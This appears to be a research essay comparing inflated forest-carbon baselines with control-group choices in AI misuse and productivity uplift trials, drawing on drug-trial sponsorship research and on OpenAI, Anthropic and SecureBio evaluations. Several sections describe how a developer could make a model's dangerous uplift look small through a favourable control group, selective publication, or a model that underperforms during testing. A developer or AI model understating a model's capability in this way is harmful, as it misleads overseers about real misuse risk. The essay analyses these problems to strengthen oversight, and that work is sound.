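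If the country would still have lost 100,000 hectares without the programme, the programme is still saving forest. The new baseline hides this saving because it already includes the programme's effect. A moving AI baseline hides added danger in the same way, since each model's effect becomes part of the baseline for the next. However, an AI developer will want the new baseline, while the forest country will want to keep the old one.

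But a forest scheme that never updates its baseline can be just as wrong. If beef prices fall and the country would now lose only 85,000 hectares without the programme, the old baseline still credits the programme with saving 20,000 hectares, four times the true 5,000. The matched land that evaluators use avoids both errors, because its losses change with the market but aren't affected by the programme.

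An AI study can do something similar by giving its control group everything available today except AI. Hong and colleagues did roughly this in their laboratory trial. Their baseline included new instructional videos and any other improvements in public information since 2021, but excluded the effect of AI models released in that period. A comparison with actual conditions in 2021 would have attributed those other improvements to AI as well.

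This baseline avoids the creep in the example, because releasing a new model doesn't directly raise the control group's score. It also resembles the Californian exclusion, which counts public sources but not other AI models. AI can still affect the baseline, since people in the control group may have learned from chatbots before the trial and may read web pages that a chatbot wrote. As both become more common, the control group's score will rise and the measured uplift will shrink, even if researchers block every AI tool during the trial.

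## When does an AI developer gain from choosing the comparison?

A forest project gains from a high baseline. A misuse tester who wants a low result gains from a well-equipped control group, while a productivity vendor gains from a poorly equipped one. An AI developer can have both interests, because it may test a model for misuse and also sell it as a work tool. It may want a low misuse result because that means fewer safeguards to build and fewer limits on what customers can do.

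### One model and three control groups

Suppose 40% of novices can plan a difficult laboratory procedure with a new AI model. Researchers could compare that rate with the rate for people who have a search engine, a search engine with AI summaries, or a search engine and an older chatbot.

| Control group's tools | Control group's success rate | Uplift | Ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
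| Search alone | 10% | 30 points | 4 | About 30 |
| Search with AI summaries | 20% | 20 points | 2 | About 80 |
| Search and an older chatbot | 32% | 8 points | 1.25 | About 560 |

The last column shows how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the uplift. If a company recruited 80 people per group and gave the control group the older chatbot, it would have only about an 18% chance of detecting a difference. It could then truthfully report that it had found no significant uplift.

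A safety team that wants to justify light safeguards would prefer the chatbot comparison, while a sales team would prefer search alone, because "four times as likely to succeed" is a better advertisement than "1.25 times as likely". Both teams might be describing the same skill, since planning a legitimate virus experiment takes much of the same knowledge as planning a dangerous one.

A small change in the baseline also affects forest projects and misuse tests differently. If credits sell for $10 each, raising a forest baseline by 1,000 tonnes earns another $10,000, as long as emissions stay below it. A misuse result matters mainly when it crosses a threshold. Suppose a developer must add costly safeguards once uplift reaches 15 points. It can avoid them by choosing the chatbot as the control group, but not either of the other two. If the threshold were 5 points, the developer would need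 the safeguards under all three comparisons, and if it were 35, under none. Developers are therefore most tempted to choose a favourable comparison when a model is near a threshold and the rules don't specify the control group. OpenAI's biology threshold leaves less room for this because it specifies the tools of 2021.

A developer gains less from a low result if it has already built the safeguards for an earlier model. It may even prefer a high result, because evidence that a model is dangerous also advertises how capable it is, and a company with strong safeguards might welcome rules that force its rivals to pay for similar ones. It is therefore risky to infer a developer's intentions from whether its results are high or low.

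### From forest levers to trial levers

Each choice that can raise a forest baseline has a rough counterpart in AI studies.

| Choice in a forest project | Choice in an AI study | Makes misuse uplift look small | Makes productivity gains look large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference area | Participants | People who can already do the task | People who struggle without AI |
| Reference period | Age of the control group's tools | Recent tools, including AI | Tools from before AI |
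| Forecasting model | Estimated time without AI | Short estimates | Long estimates |
| Methodology | Task, time limit and scoring | A task where AI helps little | A task that suits the product |
| Which land to enrol | Which studies to run or publish | Leaving out high results | Leaving out low results |

Choosing a trial's participants is the loosest match to choosing a REDD+ reference area. Changing the reference area changes only the baseline, but a trial draws both of its groups from the same pool, so recruiting different people changes the results of both groups. Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time without AI and 25% with it, while trained biologists succeed 60% of the time without it and 70% with it. A trial of biologists would show an uplift of 10 percentage points, half the figure for novices, even with a perfectly fair control group. That result is misleading only if someone applies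 it to novices.

Researchers often can't recruit the people they most want to study. Paskov and colleagues point out that misuse trials have to use students or professionals in place of real attackers, who have different motives and incentives. Money limits the choice in ordinary fields too. One expert they interviewed had studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. A developer could choose participants to its own advantage, but an odd choice may have an innocent explanation.

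The age of the control group's tools corresponds more closely to the REDD+ reference period, since both determine how far back the comparison goes. A vendor of AI productivity tools benefits when the control group uses tools that predate AI, much as a forest project developer benefits when the reference period includes years of heavy clearing.

Estimates of how long a task would take without AI play the same role as forest forecasts in REDD+. For Anthropic's crop-disease exercise, these estimates ranged from 40 to 95 working days, and Anthropic reported the whole range. Quoting only the top estimate would have made the apparent speed-up 2.4 times as large as quoting only the bottom one.

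As with forest methodologies, several choices of task can be defensible and give very different answers. A misuse trial can test only a few of the routes an attacker might take. One of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. A developer that had tried four routes in small pilots could run its full trial on the one where the model had helped least. Readers would see a well-run trial and might never learn about the pilots.

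Selective publication can produce a favourable result even if every trial is fair. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 20% to 30%, and a company runs four identical trials with 50 people in each group. The measured uplift will vary by chance around the true value of 10 points, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. On average, the lowest of the four results will be about 1 point and the highest about 19. The company could publish only the lowest to make the model look safe, or only the highest to make it look useful.

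Few companies would pay for four full trials of the same thing, but a single trial with several tasks and scoring methods offers a similar choice at lower cost. Security or commercial concerns also keep some results private. Of the 16 studies Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, researchers had published nine, had four under review, and didn't expect to publish the other three because of such concerns. A study of weapons-related work may well contain details that nobody should publish, but outsiders can't tell whether the missing studies found more uplift than the published ones.

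### When the AI group underperforms

A developer can also get a low uplift result without changing the control group if people in the AI group use the model badly or the model refuses to help them.

In the invented example, suppose the control group has search with AI summaries and succeeds 20% of the time. If many people in the AI group have never used a chatbot, only 28% of that group might succeed instead of 40%. The uplift would fall from 20 points to 8, the same as in a trial with a practised AI group and a control group using the older chatbot. To correct the first trial, researchers should check how well the AI group used the model. To correct the second, they should question the control group's tools.

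The forest equivalent is a map that omits deforestation inside the project, which makes the claimed saving too large even if the baseline is correct.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows how the AI side can underperform by accident. ChatGPT agent was a version of the chatbot that could browse the web and run code. While the biosecurity organisation SecureBio was testing it on biology questions, it apparently began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds instead of working through long chains of searches and reasoning. It then scored below o3, an older OpenAI model, on that part of the test. The questions and the comparison model had not changed, so a reader who saw only the scores might have thought the new product was less capable than it was.

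OpenAI tried to limit such errors by testing a version of the model trained not to refuse requests and by prompting it in several ways. It still described its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, more training or more time might have revealed further abilities. Underestimating a model's abilities is the dangerous error in a misuse test, whereas a productivity vendor has a strong incentive to train its users well.

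### What happens when drug companies choose the comparison

Drug trials are the best available evidence of what happens when a company pays for a randomised trial of its own product. Industry funds an estimated 70% of clinical trials, and a sponsor can choose the control group's treatment.

Company-funded trials of newer antipsychotic drugs usually favoured the sponsor's drug. For *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres and colleagues hid the drугs' names and doses in the abstracts of 30 such trials. Two doctors then judged which drug each abstract favoured, and in 27 of the 30 they picked the sponsor's. Trials comparing the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions under different sponsors.

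Some trials gave the competing drug at a poor dose. Research from the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses bring more side effects without more benefit. Its manufacturer ran trials at 2 to 6 mg, while some competitors' trials allowed up to 12 mg. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, which ruled out its most effective dose of 20 mg. Heres and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that these dosing choices affected the results. An AI study could similarly give the control group a good older chatbot but too little time or training to use it well.

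Weak control treatments are fairly common in cancer research. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials*, examined 453 trials approved in China between 2016 and 2021. In 60 of them (13%), the control group received a treatment that guidelines didn't recommend or ranked below an alternative. They also report that 17% of US cancer drug approvals from 2013 to 2018 relied on trials with weak controls, and that 11% of cancer trials in major journals from 2017 to 2021 had weak controls.

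But weak controls didn't clearly make the trials more likely to succeed. All 12 of the Chinese trials with weak controls and public results were positive, compared with 78 of the other 93 (84%), and chance could explain the difference. A real effect would have been hard to detect with so few trials and such a high success rate in both groups. The comparison also counts only whether a trial succeeded, so it could miss an exaggerated benefit. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* argues that two prostate cancer trials probably overstated how much the new drugs extended patients' lives, because the control groups received a placebo when modestly effective treatments were available.

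Reviews covering many diseases find a moderate overall association between company funding and favourable results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed 75 papers. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51), although Cochrane rated that evidence low quality.

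The company-funded studies scored no worse on standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups, and did better at keeping patients and researchers from knowing who had received which treatment. A checklist that covers only how well researchers ran a trial can therefore miss a favourable choice of comparison. An AI trial could likewise have flawless randomisation and still use a comparison that favours its funder.

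*Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 192 trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. Industry funded 95 of them. Among these, the odds of a result favouring the drug under test were about 20 times as high when its own manufacturer had paid. The confidence interval ran from 4 to 93, so the association was strong but its size was very uncertain. Favourable results don't prove bias, though, because a company may pay for trials that it has good reason to expect its drug to win.

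*Industry sponsorship bias in research findings* (Naci, Dias and Ades, 2014) later examined how far statins lowered cholesterol rather than which drug won. The reductions in company-funded and other trials differed by an average of only 1.77 mg per decilitre of blood, and the range of uncertainty included zero. Naci and colleagues concluded that real differences between the drugs and doses explained the earlier pattern. Both findings can be true, because a company that pays to test its strong statin against a weak one can get the result it wants even if the trial measures both drugs accurately.

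*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) dealt with this problem by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor outperformed Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker was involved, and was 73% more likely to be the best drug in the trial.

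Companies tended to test their drugs against weaker competitors, but that can't explain the 49% because Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs. The sponsors also didn't seem to gain much from features such as dose, trial length and patients' age, which explained about 4% of the effect. The interval ran from −38% to 45%, though, so these features could have mattered more.

Publication seems to have mattered much more. Companies were more likely to publish trials in which their own drug had done well. Of 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in Oostrom's data, so there may have been about four trials for each one with known results. Oostrom estimated the effect of adding the missing trials under three assumptions:

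| Trials added to the published ones | Reduction in the sponsorship effect |
|---|---|
| Each known unpublished trial, once | 20% |
| Enough to make each known unpublished trial one of four | About 50% |
| Enough to make every trial in the data one of four | About 90% |

The last figure assumes that trials whose results are still unavailable resemble the unpublished trials whose results became available. That may be wrong, since companies might hide their worst results most carefully, or leave trials unpublished for reasons unrelated to the results, such as a change of staff. Oostrom also found a smaller sponsorship effect in trials published after 2005, when leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Other reporting standards were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain all of the difference.

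For AI, this research suggests that choosing which results to publish could matter as much as choosing the control group. It applies most directly to productivity studies, since drug companies and software vendors both want to show a large benefit. A misuse tester who wants to show a small effect is more like a drug company that wants to report few side effects. There is much less evidence on how funding affects reported harms. Cochrane found only four papers comparing them, and the ratio of 1.37 had an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is too wide to show whether funding made a difference.

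In drug trials designed to show that two treatments are about equally good, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference to disregard. Heres and colleagues criticised trials that would have accepted a drug as equivalent if it achieved just over 60% of its competitor's effect. A developer that wants to report no meaningful uplift has the same kind of choice. In the three-control example, the 8-point gain over the older chatbot counts as negligible if the developer disregards differences below 10 points, but not if it disregards only those below 5.

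### What AI developers have done so far

The AI trials described in earlier sections include no documented case of a developer choosing a comparison because it would give a favourable result. GitHub's coding task suited its product but was also a practical choice, and Anthropic's internet-only control group in 2025 probably made its model look more dangerous.

This is weak evidence of good behaviour, because favourable choices are hard to see from outside and companies disclose little about how they design their studies. Only one of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed worked for an AI company. To show that a developer had picked a control group to get a favourable result, an investigator would need something like earlier pilots or rejected designs. The published misuse trials also can't support an analysis like Oostrom's, which requires many trials of the same comparison by funders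 with different interests. There are only a handful of misuse trials, and most use different tasks.

A decision by OpenAI is better evidence that developers don't always exploit uncertainty. In July 2025, the company had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it still treated the product as having High capability in biology and chemistry, which required stronger safeguards.

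OpenAI explained that its previous models had already been close to the threshold. Each recent improvement might look minor on its own, but it believed that together they could take a model across, and it counted the accumulated gains. A developer that wanted to benefit from a moving baseline would have compared the new product only with o3 and emphasised how little had changed.

The test results were mixed enough to support a more convenient decision:

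| Test of ChatGPT agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Ten hard biology questions that required searching the literature | 4 correct, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 |
| Fifteen virology questions that o3 usually got wrong | No improvement over o3 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Better than earlier models, but below the median expert score of 42% |
| Designing new biological threats | No significant uplift beyond existing resources, according to outside experts |

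OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could help users significantly, especially graduate students and researchers moving in from other fields who had laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills and judgement. The experts found errors that could set a partly trained attacker back by months and cost thousands of dollars. A company looking for reasons to choose the lower category could have emphasized those errors.

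None of the seven biological evaluations OpenAI listed was an uplift trial with a control group. The experts instead judged how much the model might help, as the graders did in Anthropic's later exercises. The decision therefore shows how OpenAI handled uncertain evidence, but not how it would choose a control group if a trial could settle the question.

The precautionary choice was also fairly easy to accept, because OpenAI could still release the product with safeguards. Treating the model as High also avoided the expense and delay of a trial to find out whether it had crossed the threshold. A harder test of a company's caution would be a result that forced it to postpone an important release or lose a large part of its revenue. Still, the safeguards were a burden, and OpenAI accepted them when it could have used its own evidence to argue for waiting.

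### What understating the danger could cost

A developer that understates a model's danger could lose customers and face legal claims if somebody later uses the model in an attack. If it has published its choice of control group, investigators can ask why it chose a strong one. California's law also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so a company whose framework specifies a comparison with 2021 tools would take a legal risk by using this year's chatbots instead. The risk is smaller if the framework doesn't specify the comparison.

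These costs discourage deliberate understatement, but they may be too small to prevent it. Suppose the safeguards for a model would cost $20 million a year, and going without them adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that causes $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so society is better off with the safeguards. But if the company could pay at most $5 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $5 million a year. It would save $15 million a year on average by leaving the safeguards out.

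Damage to its reputation could change that calculation, since a company may lose business long before anyone proves it liable. But its reputation suffers only if people discover the understatement. More than a decade passed between the Kariba forest project's first forecast and Verra's finding that most of the credits were excess. Outsiders may find it even harder to check a misuse trial. They can use the released model, but its safeguards may block the questions used in the trial, and the developer decides who gets access to a version without those safeguards.

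## Which forest safeguards would work for AI uplift studies?

Forest certifiers and researchers have adopted or proposed six safeguards against inflated baselines. Most would also help AI uplift studies, and some would work better there because researchers can watch people do a task without AI. The main exception is scheduled resetting, which corrects outdated forest baselines but can hide an increase in the danger AI poses.

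| Forest safeguard | AI equivalent | Does it exist? | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider sets the baseline | An outsider chooses the control group's tools | In a few trials | Yes |
| Credits only against land measured ex post | Uplift counts only if people have done the task without AI | In randomised trials, but not in expert estimates | Yes, though later use of the model remains a forecast |
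| Placebo tests | Testing an estimate on work done without AI | In part | Yes for estimates, but it adds little to a randomised trial |
| Deductions for uncertainty | Using the less convenient end of the confidence interval | Informally | Yes, if the threshold is a number |
| Scheduled resets | Updating the control group's tools | At some companies | Only alongside a fixed comparison |
| Publishing data for re-analysis | Publishing control conditions and individual scores | Rarely | Yes, with restricted access to dangerous details |

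### Taking the baseline out of the developer's hands

In November 2023, Verra released VM0048, a methodology for projects that protect forest from unplanned clearing. Developers no longer choose a reference area or forecast its losses. Verra's *Estimation of Emission Reductions from Avoiding Unplanned Deforestation* (2024) contains the detailed rules. Mapping firms hired by Verra measure past forest loss across a whole jurisdiction, such as a Brazilian state, then divide the expected future loss among all the forest there according to risk.

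Suppose the firms expect a state to lose 50,000 hectares a year and assign 400 of them to one project. Raising that project's baseline to 800 would mean taking 400 hectares of expected loss from other land in the state. Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026) compares this to sharing out a single pie. Under the old rules, neighbouring developers made separate forecasts, and their total could exceed the loss expected for the whole state.

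The change should reduce the number of credits. Calyx Global compared 15 established Brazilian projects with the new maps and estimated that they could issue about 40% fewer credits on average. Almost half could lose at least 50%, and some could lose 90% or more. Fontes, Silva and Platts, of the rating firm BeZero, also found that the new maps bring many baselines closer to independent ones. But if a project claims four times what it should, which was about average in the synthesis by Swinfield and colleagues, a 40% cut still leaves the claim at 2.4 times the right amount. This is only a rough guide, because the 15 Brazilian projects' claims may have been inflated by a different amount.

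Developers also keep some discretion, because they still estimate how much carbon each hectare holds and measure the forest loss inside their own projects. Calyx Global notes that the maps can assign a well-protected reserve the same risk as any other forest near a clearing. It also found developers requesting verification before the new maps became compulsory for them. Of five Peruvian projects seeking verification in April 2026, only three were going to use the maps.

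Swinfield and colleagues describe the mapping firms as having no direct financial stake in the number of credits. Whether that is right depends on how the firms are paid. Verra has announced that it and the firms will each receive part of the fee for allocating a baseline to a project, but it has not announced how it sets the fee. A flat fee would give the firms no financial stake in the result, while a fee per hectare of expected loss would reward high baselines. Staff at one of the firms, TerraCarbon, also helped write the rules it now applies. Even so, the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which judges the quality of credits, accepted VM0048, with conditions, as meeting its standards in its *Decision on the approval of a carbon-credit Category* (2025).

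The Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART) issues credits to whole countries and states. Rainforest Foundation US counts programmes in 27 jurisdictions. ART's standard, TREES, normally sets the baseline at a jurisdiction's average emissions over five years, so a government has little room to argue for a rising trend or add an allowance for planned roads.

An average of past deforestation is harder to manipulate than a forecast, but it can still be wrong without any manipulation, as with the errors of up to 100% in places with no programme. Schneider, Lauer and colleagues (2025), in *Inputs to the draft ART TREES 3.0 standard*, analysed past deforestation in tropical countries and found that the average for one five-year period often predicted the next five years poorly.

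These errors don't cancel out across jurisdictions. Suppose two states each have a baseline of 100, and neither does anything to protect its forest. One loses 70 and the other 130. The first earns 30 credits, but the second doesn't have to give any up.

Schneider and colleagues also objected that the draft let jurisdictions with a lot of forest and little clearing earn credits based on 0.05% of their carbon stock without showing that their forests were in danger. They cite an analysis of 310 such jurisdictions, in which 43% went on to lose forest more slowly than before. ART has since finalised version 3.0 of the standard.

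The equivalent safeguard in an AI study is to have an outside body choose the control group's tools, recruit the participants and grade their work. This should work better than it does for forests, because the outside body can measure how the control group performs instead of predicting it. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues came close to this, since its funders had no authority over the design.

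AI developers could also share a control group, much as forest projects now share a jurisdiction's expected forest loss. If five companies each tested a model with 50 people and a separate control group of 50, they would need 500 participants. With one control group of 50 for all five models, they would need 300, and each comparison would be just as precise. No company could choose a weaker or stronger control group than its rivals. But the five models would have to be ready at about the same time, and an unusually good or bad control group would distort all five results.

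### Who checks AI uplift evidence now?

Anthropic has made the most detailed promises about outside review, but they apply to few uplift trials. Its policy requires a full external review of a risk report only if both the model it covers has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. A biological uplift trial with a badly chosen control group wouldn't trigger a review by itself.

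Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the trust must approve them. A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The policy doesn't specify who pays for the review. If Anthropic pays, the reviewer has a milder version of the forest auditors' conflict of interest, because the trust's approval and the rules on financial ties offer some protection.

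Reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the report and have 30 days to comment publicly. They may publish criticism of Anthropic as long as they don't reveal confidential information. They can point out a poor control group, but the policy doesn't provide for them to run another trial. Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures. The check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which is much the same job forest auditors were doing when they approved inflated baselines.

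Some outside organisations run their own tests on the models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity organisation's tests of an OpenAI model with its biological safety filters turned off. OpenAI suggested how to get the model's best performance, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. The model scored higher than any human expert on all four tests of biological knowledge.

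SecureBio also reported that the model gave "meaningful expert uplift". Its own scientists judged this after using the model, and the report describes no control group. The testing was independent, but it didn't measure uplift as a trial would. The report doesn't disclose who paid for the testing. SecureBio did publish a result unflattering to the model, which refused only 66% of high-risk requests after its limited release, compared with over 90% for the best models.

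Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, can more easily be impartial because they don't sell the models. They still need a developer's cooperation to test a model before release or without its safeguards.

Most companies' policies promise less outside scrutiny than Anthropic's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. The paper found independent oversight "largely absent", and seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. These scores cover written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it has promised.

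### Counting only what somebody has measured

The strictest remedy for inflated forecasts is to stop using them. Swinfield and colleagues propose issuing credits only after comparing a project's forest losses with those on similar unprotected land over the same years. This needn't delay the credits, because certifiers already have to wait for measurements of the project itself. Certifiers have begun using such methods for tree planting and forest management, but not for avoided deforestation.

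The main drawback of ex post methods is that a developer must pay for patrols and work with farmers for years without knowing how many credits the project will earn. These methods would also issue far fewer credits, so prices would have to rise to cover the cost of the work. The UK's Woodland Carbon Code compromises by letting landowners take credits based on a forecast or wait for verified credits that are worth more.

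A randomised trial already follows this rule because its control group does the task at the same time as the AI group. The rule would mainly affect studies that estimate unaided performance, such as Anthropic's crop-disease exercise or its use of Claude conversations to calculate time saved. Their results could still be useful, but companies would have to call them estimates and couldn't use them alone to show that a model was below a threshold.

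Even a good trial can't measure what people will do with a model after its release. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that researchers often confuse how well people use a model now with how well they would use it after a few years of practice. A forest certifier can wait for the outcome before issuing credits, but a safety team has to decide on safeguards before anyone can misuse the released model.

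Companies could release an AI tool in stages and afterwards measure its effect on productivity. Suppose a company has only enough computing power to give an AI assistant to half its offices this month, and picks them by location. Researchers could compare the two halves until the remaining offices receive it. Paskov and colleagues report that one expert saw this as a cheap opportunity that few companies use. This method wouldn't work for biological attacks, which are too rare and secret to compare this way.

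### Testing a method where the right answer is zero

A placebo test applies a method to a place where nothing happened. If the method finds an effect there, the method is wrong. Rau, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits*, chose 27 tropical forest sites that resembled real projects but had no REDD+ activity. (The preprint, *A placebo approach to evaluate methods of counterfactual estimation for REDD+*, gives the number as 40, although its data files contain 27.)

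The team pretended that a project had started at each site in 2011. It then used four methods to estimate the annual rate of forest loss from 2011 to 2021 and compared the estimates with the actual rate. The first three methods used only information available in 2011.

| Method | Average error, percentage points a year | Fit (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| The site's own past loss | 0.90 | 0.13 |
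| Past loss on similar land in the region | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Past loss on land that had looked like the site ten years earlier | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Loss on matched land in 2011–2021 | 0.48 | 0.85 |

A fit of zero means the method did no better than assigning every site the average loss. Measuring matched land after the fact was clearly the most accurate method. The third and fourth methods matched land the same way and differed only in the years they used, so the gap between them is good evidence that conditions changed after 2011.

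All three forecasting methods in the test predicted too little forest loss on average, by 0.21 to 0.85 points a year, so the test doesn't show that forecasts are naturally inflated. Rau and colleagues suggest that deforestation may have accelerated at these sites. Project developers' own baselines were usually too high, so their errors probably came from their choice of reference areas and models as well as from the difficulty of prediction.

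The ex post method had the opposite bias and overestimated the loss by about 0.30 points a year. That is more than the 0.22 to 0.26 points that real projects prevented, according to Guizar-Coutiño's evaluations. If those evaluations had the same bias, real projects saved less forest than they appeared to. But they may not have had the same bias, because the placebo sites were probably losing forest faster than real projects' matched land. The average error at the placebo sites was larger than the entire annual loss on matched land for a typical real project.

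Some members of the team help run an organisation that promotes the winning matching method. The team published its data and code, so anyone who doubts the result can rerun the test or enter another method. Rau and colleagues want a permanent public set of placebo sites where developers of new methods could show that their methods work.

The direct equivalent in AI is a trial in which both groups get the same tools. Researchers would learn little from it about a randomised trial's baseline, since random assignment already makes the groups equal on average. The result would also be hard to interpret, because with 50 people per group and a 25% success rate, chance alone would make the groups differ by at least 10 percentage points about 30% of the time.

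A placebo test would be much more useful for estimates of unaided work. Suppose a team without AI takes 10 working days to design a defence against a crop disease, and graders who don't know whether the team used AI estimate that the task would take 15 days without it. Their estimate would imply a speed-up of 1.5 times, even though the team used no AI. If Anthropic's graders made the same error in its crop-disease exercise, correcting it would reduce the speed-up from 20 to 48 times to about 13 to 32 times. Anthropic has partly tested Claude's estimates in this way, using software tasks with recorded times.

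Researchers who compare output before and after AI arrived could test their method with a false start date, as Rau's team did. If they find that AI doubled a company's output in 2018, before the company had any AI assistants, something else must have caused the increase.

### Making uncertainty count against the developer

A certifier can also deduct credits when an estimate is uncertain. Suppose a project's estimated saving is 500 hectares, with a standard error of 200. If the certifier credits only the amount it is 90% sure the project exceeded, the developer gets credits for 244 hectares.

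Buyers can reduce the loss by combining projects. Ten such projects would save an estimated 5,000 hectares. If their errors were unrelated, the same rule would credit the group with about 4,190 hectares, compared with 2,440 if the certifier treated each project separately. But errors are often related, as they were in Brazil.

A deduction also helps only if the certifier counts the main sources of error. Calyx Global found that VM0048 doesn't fully account for the uncertainty in its risk maps when calculating credits. Schneider and colleagues criticised the TREES draft for not allowing for ordinary swings in deforestation from one period to the next.

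In AI misuse trials, the cautious estimate of uplift is the high end of the confidence interval, because underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it. In the previous section's example, 40% of novices succeeded with a new model and 32% with an older chatbot, and a developer needed costly safeguards once uplift reached 15 points. With 80 people per group, the 95% confidence interval around the 8-point difference extends up to about 23 points, so the developer would need the safeguards. It would have to test about 360 people per group to bring the upper end below 15 points.

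Developers would then have less reason to run small trials, because a wide interval would make it harder to avoid the safeguards. Some developers would add the safeguards rather than pay for a trial of 720 people, which would be reasonable. A company advertising productivity gains should instead have to quote the lower end of the interval.

OpenAI took a similarly cautious view of ChatGPT agent. But a formal rule needs a numerical threshold, and companies rarely set one. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies, and all of them scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

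### Resetting the baseline without losing the total

VM0048 baselines last six years, compared with ten under the older rules, so a bad forecast has less time to generate excess credits. TREES uses five-year periods, and according to ART (2025), its crediting level is updated regularly but can't increase. A government therefore can't let deforestation rise for five years and then earn credits against the higher level.

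Schneider and colleagues point out that this restriction applies only to jurisdictions that stay. Under the draft, a jurisdiction could leave after one five-year period, unless it was selling credits to airlines under an international scheme that required it to stay for 20 years. A jurisdiction that had earned too many credits could leave and keep them, much as the Kariba project did.

For misuse, regular baseline resets alone would let the small increases described earlier build up. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. The restriction on baseline increases is the part of TREES worth copying. Under a similar rule, an AI company could update its tests but could not raise the success rate it compares a new model with just because older AI models had improved.

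A company could also use two control groups, one with the tools of a fixed year and one with current AI. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with tools from 2023, 32% with today's best available chatbot, and 40% with the new model. The results then add up:

Total uplift since 2023 = uplift from existing AI + uplift from the new model

30 points = 22 points + 8 points

A safety team can use the 30 points to judge how strong society's defences need to be, and the 8 points to judge what this release would change. A company that reported only the smaller figure would be leaving out a result it already had. In a productivity study, a buyer who already uses an AI assistant would care most about the 8 points, while an economist studying the effect of AI since 2023 would want the 30.

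The extra group need not cost much. Detecting the 8-point difference would take about 560 people in each of two groups, but detecting the 30-point difference would take only about 30 more people, using 2023 tools. At $1,500 per participant, the two large groups would cost $1.68 million and the extra group $45,000. A company that could afford only 80 people per group would still detect the total uplift.

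Recreating the conditions of 2023 is difficult because the internet and people's skills have changed since then. Old AI models are easier to preserve, and Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers keep fixed versions available to researchers, through secure facilities if necessary.

Researchers could track the other changes by running a small control group without AI on the same task every year. If its success rate rose from 10% to 16% over three years, they would know that people's skills or the internet had changed, even though nobody in the group had used AI during the test. They couldn't tell how much of the rise came from earlier use of chatbots. Researchers would need to start soon, because they couldn't reconstruct missing years later.

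### Fixing the comparison in advance

The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues want clearer conventions for choosing control groups. Researchers would state which tools or working methods the AI replaces and, where possible, use a standard set of tools for common settings such as academic research. They would also match the comparison to the decision it is meant to inform, so a trial testing a 2021 threshold would not give its control group this year's chatbots.

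Conventions would make results easier to compare, but the four older Verra methodologies were also conventions, and they left developers enough options to produce very different baselines for the same forest project. An AI convention should therefore specify one control group for each question, and the companies it applies to shouldn't have the final say over its contents. Someone would also have to revise it as search engines and other ordinary tools changed.

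Preregistration means recording a study's design and main outcome before seeing the results. It stops researchers from switching to a more favourable outcome later, and a public register can reveal trials that a company never published. There is some evidence from drug research that preregistration reduces bias. But it doesn't prevent a developer from choosing a favourable control group and registering that, so it works best with a convention that limits the choice of control group.

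Registration also has to come early enough. Schneider and colleagues criticised the TREES draft for letting a jurisdiction start its first crediting period up to four years before ART accepted its plans. A government could see that deforestation had already fallen and then apply for credits. An AI developer would have a similar advantage if it could run several small pilots and register only the design that gave the result it wanted, so the register should include pilots.

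One of the experts suggested registering expectations as well. Before the trial, specialists would record what different results would mean in the real world. For example, they might agree that an uplift of 20 points on a laboratory task would justify stronger safeguards. If the trial found 22 points, the company would find it harder to dismiss the task as unrealistic. For sensitive studies, a government institute could keep the registered plan confidential and release a summary later.

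### Publishing enough for outsiders to check

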